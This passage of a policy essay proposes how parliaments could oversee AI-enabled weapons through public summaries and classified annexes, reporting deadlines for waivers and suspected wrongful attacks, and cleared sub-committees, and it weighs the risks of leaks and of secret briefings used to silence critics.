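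Parliaments can compare such rules through the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments that adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons and AI in March 2024. Its 153rd assembly, in Arusha, Tanzania, in October 2026, included a panel on parliaments' role in upholding peace in the age of military AI. Doris Mpapane, a South African MP, said there that parliaments can help by scrutinising the procurement, development and deployment of AI-enabled systems, The Citizen reports. The IPU cannot bind any government, and calls like hers do not specify which documents a parliament should demand. The IPU could help parliaments decide, because armies often buy the same weapon. If Germany published the date testers finished with version 4 of the munition, a British minister would find it hard to argue that giving Parliament the same date was too dangerous.

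### A public summary and a secret annex

If a test report from the Pentagon's operational test office is classified, American law already requires the office's director to "concurrently submit to Congress" an unclassified version. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes the rule. The timing matters because a ministry that is allowed to publish the unclassified version later can wait until it has signed the contract for the weapon.

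A parliament could require the same for every weapon or targeting system that identifies, selects or attacks targets. The ministry would write an evidence file with a one- or two-page public summary and a secret annex, with the material divided between them roughly as in the first table. It would submit the file before the main contract and again before first use, when the annex should contain results from the finished weapon.

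The ministry could print the annex's hash in the public summary. Legislators could then confirm that they were reading the same annex that the independent checker read, and historians could do the same when the annex became public.

Every year, on a date fixed by law, the ministry would also report on the full list of systems, including exempt ones, and on every waiver still in force. If it had granted no waivers, it would have to say so, because legislators could not otherwise tell whether there were none or the ministry had forgotten to list them. The ministry would have to report some events sooner.

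| Event | Deadline | What the public learns | What cleared legislators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of a review or test, or an extension | Seven days | That a waiver exists, and its end date | The weapon, the reason and the missing evidence |
| Material change | Before use, or three working days after an urgent update | The new version number and the date of its review | The change in error rates for each condition |
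| Suspected wrongful attack | Three days after the first credible report | The date, the general area and whether the ministry has suspended the weapon | The software version, the limits set and the log |

These deadlines are only suggestions, but the word "suspected" should stay. If legislators had to wait for a proven case, they might wait two years, as they did for the report on the Royal Marine landing craft. Early reports are often wrong, as officials may point out, so the ministry should list in each notice what is still unknown and send a second notice within 60 days. This would add little work. If units launched the munition 400 times in a year and 18 attacks looked suspicious, the ministry would send about one initial notice every three weeks.

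A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee would probably be the best British body to read the annex, provided that it had clearances and staff like those of the Intelligence and Security Committee. The Defence Committee already follows military purchasing, and MPs elect its members, whereas the prime minister nominates the members of the intelligence committee. Parliament would need to pass a law to create these duties. It could do so in the new Armed Forces Act that it has to pass every five years. Congress has a similar opportunity every year.

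### Expertise, leaks and silence

Few legislators are engineers, and a secret annex does little good if its readers cannot understand it. In July 2003, after a closed briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because the rules barred him from consulting his staff, he felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. His experience is a good reason to let an adviser attend such briefings. With the help of an engineer from the checker's office, members could ask which row of the test results matches the place where the army means to use the weapon, and how the weapon performed in those tests, without having to understand a classifier's weights.

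Legislators' persistence may matter more than their training. Basumallik and colleagues argue that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep a Pentagon committee on advanced AI high among the department's priorities.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. In March 2024, details of a secret Bundestag defence committee session on the Taurus cruise missile reached the press. But earlier that month, Russian media had published a recording of German air force officers discussing the same missile on a video call.

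The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people see the evidence. Suppose that 500 officials, soldiers and engineers already know the munition's weaknesses, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 39 per cent. Adding fifteen equally careful legislators and staff would raise it to about 40 per cent, and adding all 650 MPs instead would raise it to about 68 per cent. If the fifteen were each ten times as likely to leak as the insiders, the figure would be about 48 per cent. That added risk is a good reason to keep the group small and to leave the most damaging numbers out of any document that members can take away.

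The hardest objection to meet is that a member who accepts a secret briefing may lose the freedom to criticise. In December 2023 officials briefed John Healey, then Labour's defence spokesman, about a leak of data on Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. They began by serving him with a court order that forbade anyone to disclose the leak. Parliament as a whole heard nothing until July 2025, when Healey, by then defence secretary, told the Commons. The order was meant to protect people from the Taliban. But for about seven months, until Labour won the election of July 2024, Healey knew about a large failure by the ministry and could not question ministers about it in public. A minister with worse motives could brief a persistent critic to quieten him.

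Clear rules would reduce that risk. The ministry should give members the terms of a briefing in writing beforehand, and announce afterwards that it took place and which weapon it covered. The terms should leave members free to repeat anything they already knew or could learn from public sources. The sub-committee should also have the right to publish a short finding that the ministry cannot edit. It would say that the evidence supports the ministry's claims about the weapon, that it does not, or that the ministry withheld something the members needed. An enemy would learn almost nothing from this about how to defeat the munition. Members who had read nothing secret could use the finding and the public summary to question the minister in the open chamber.
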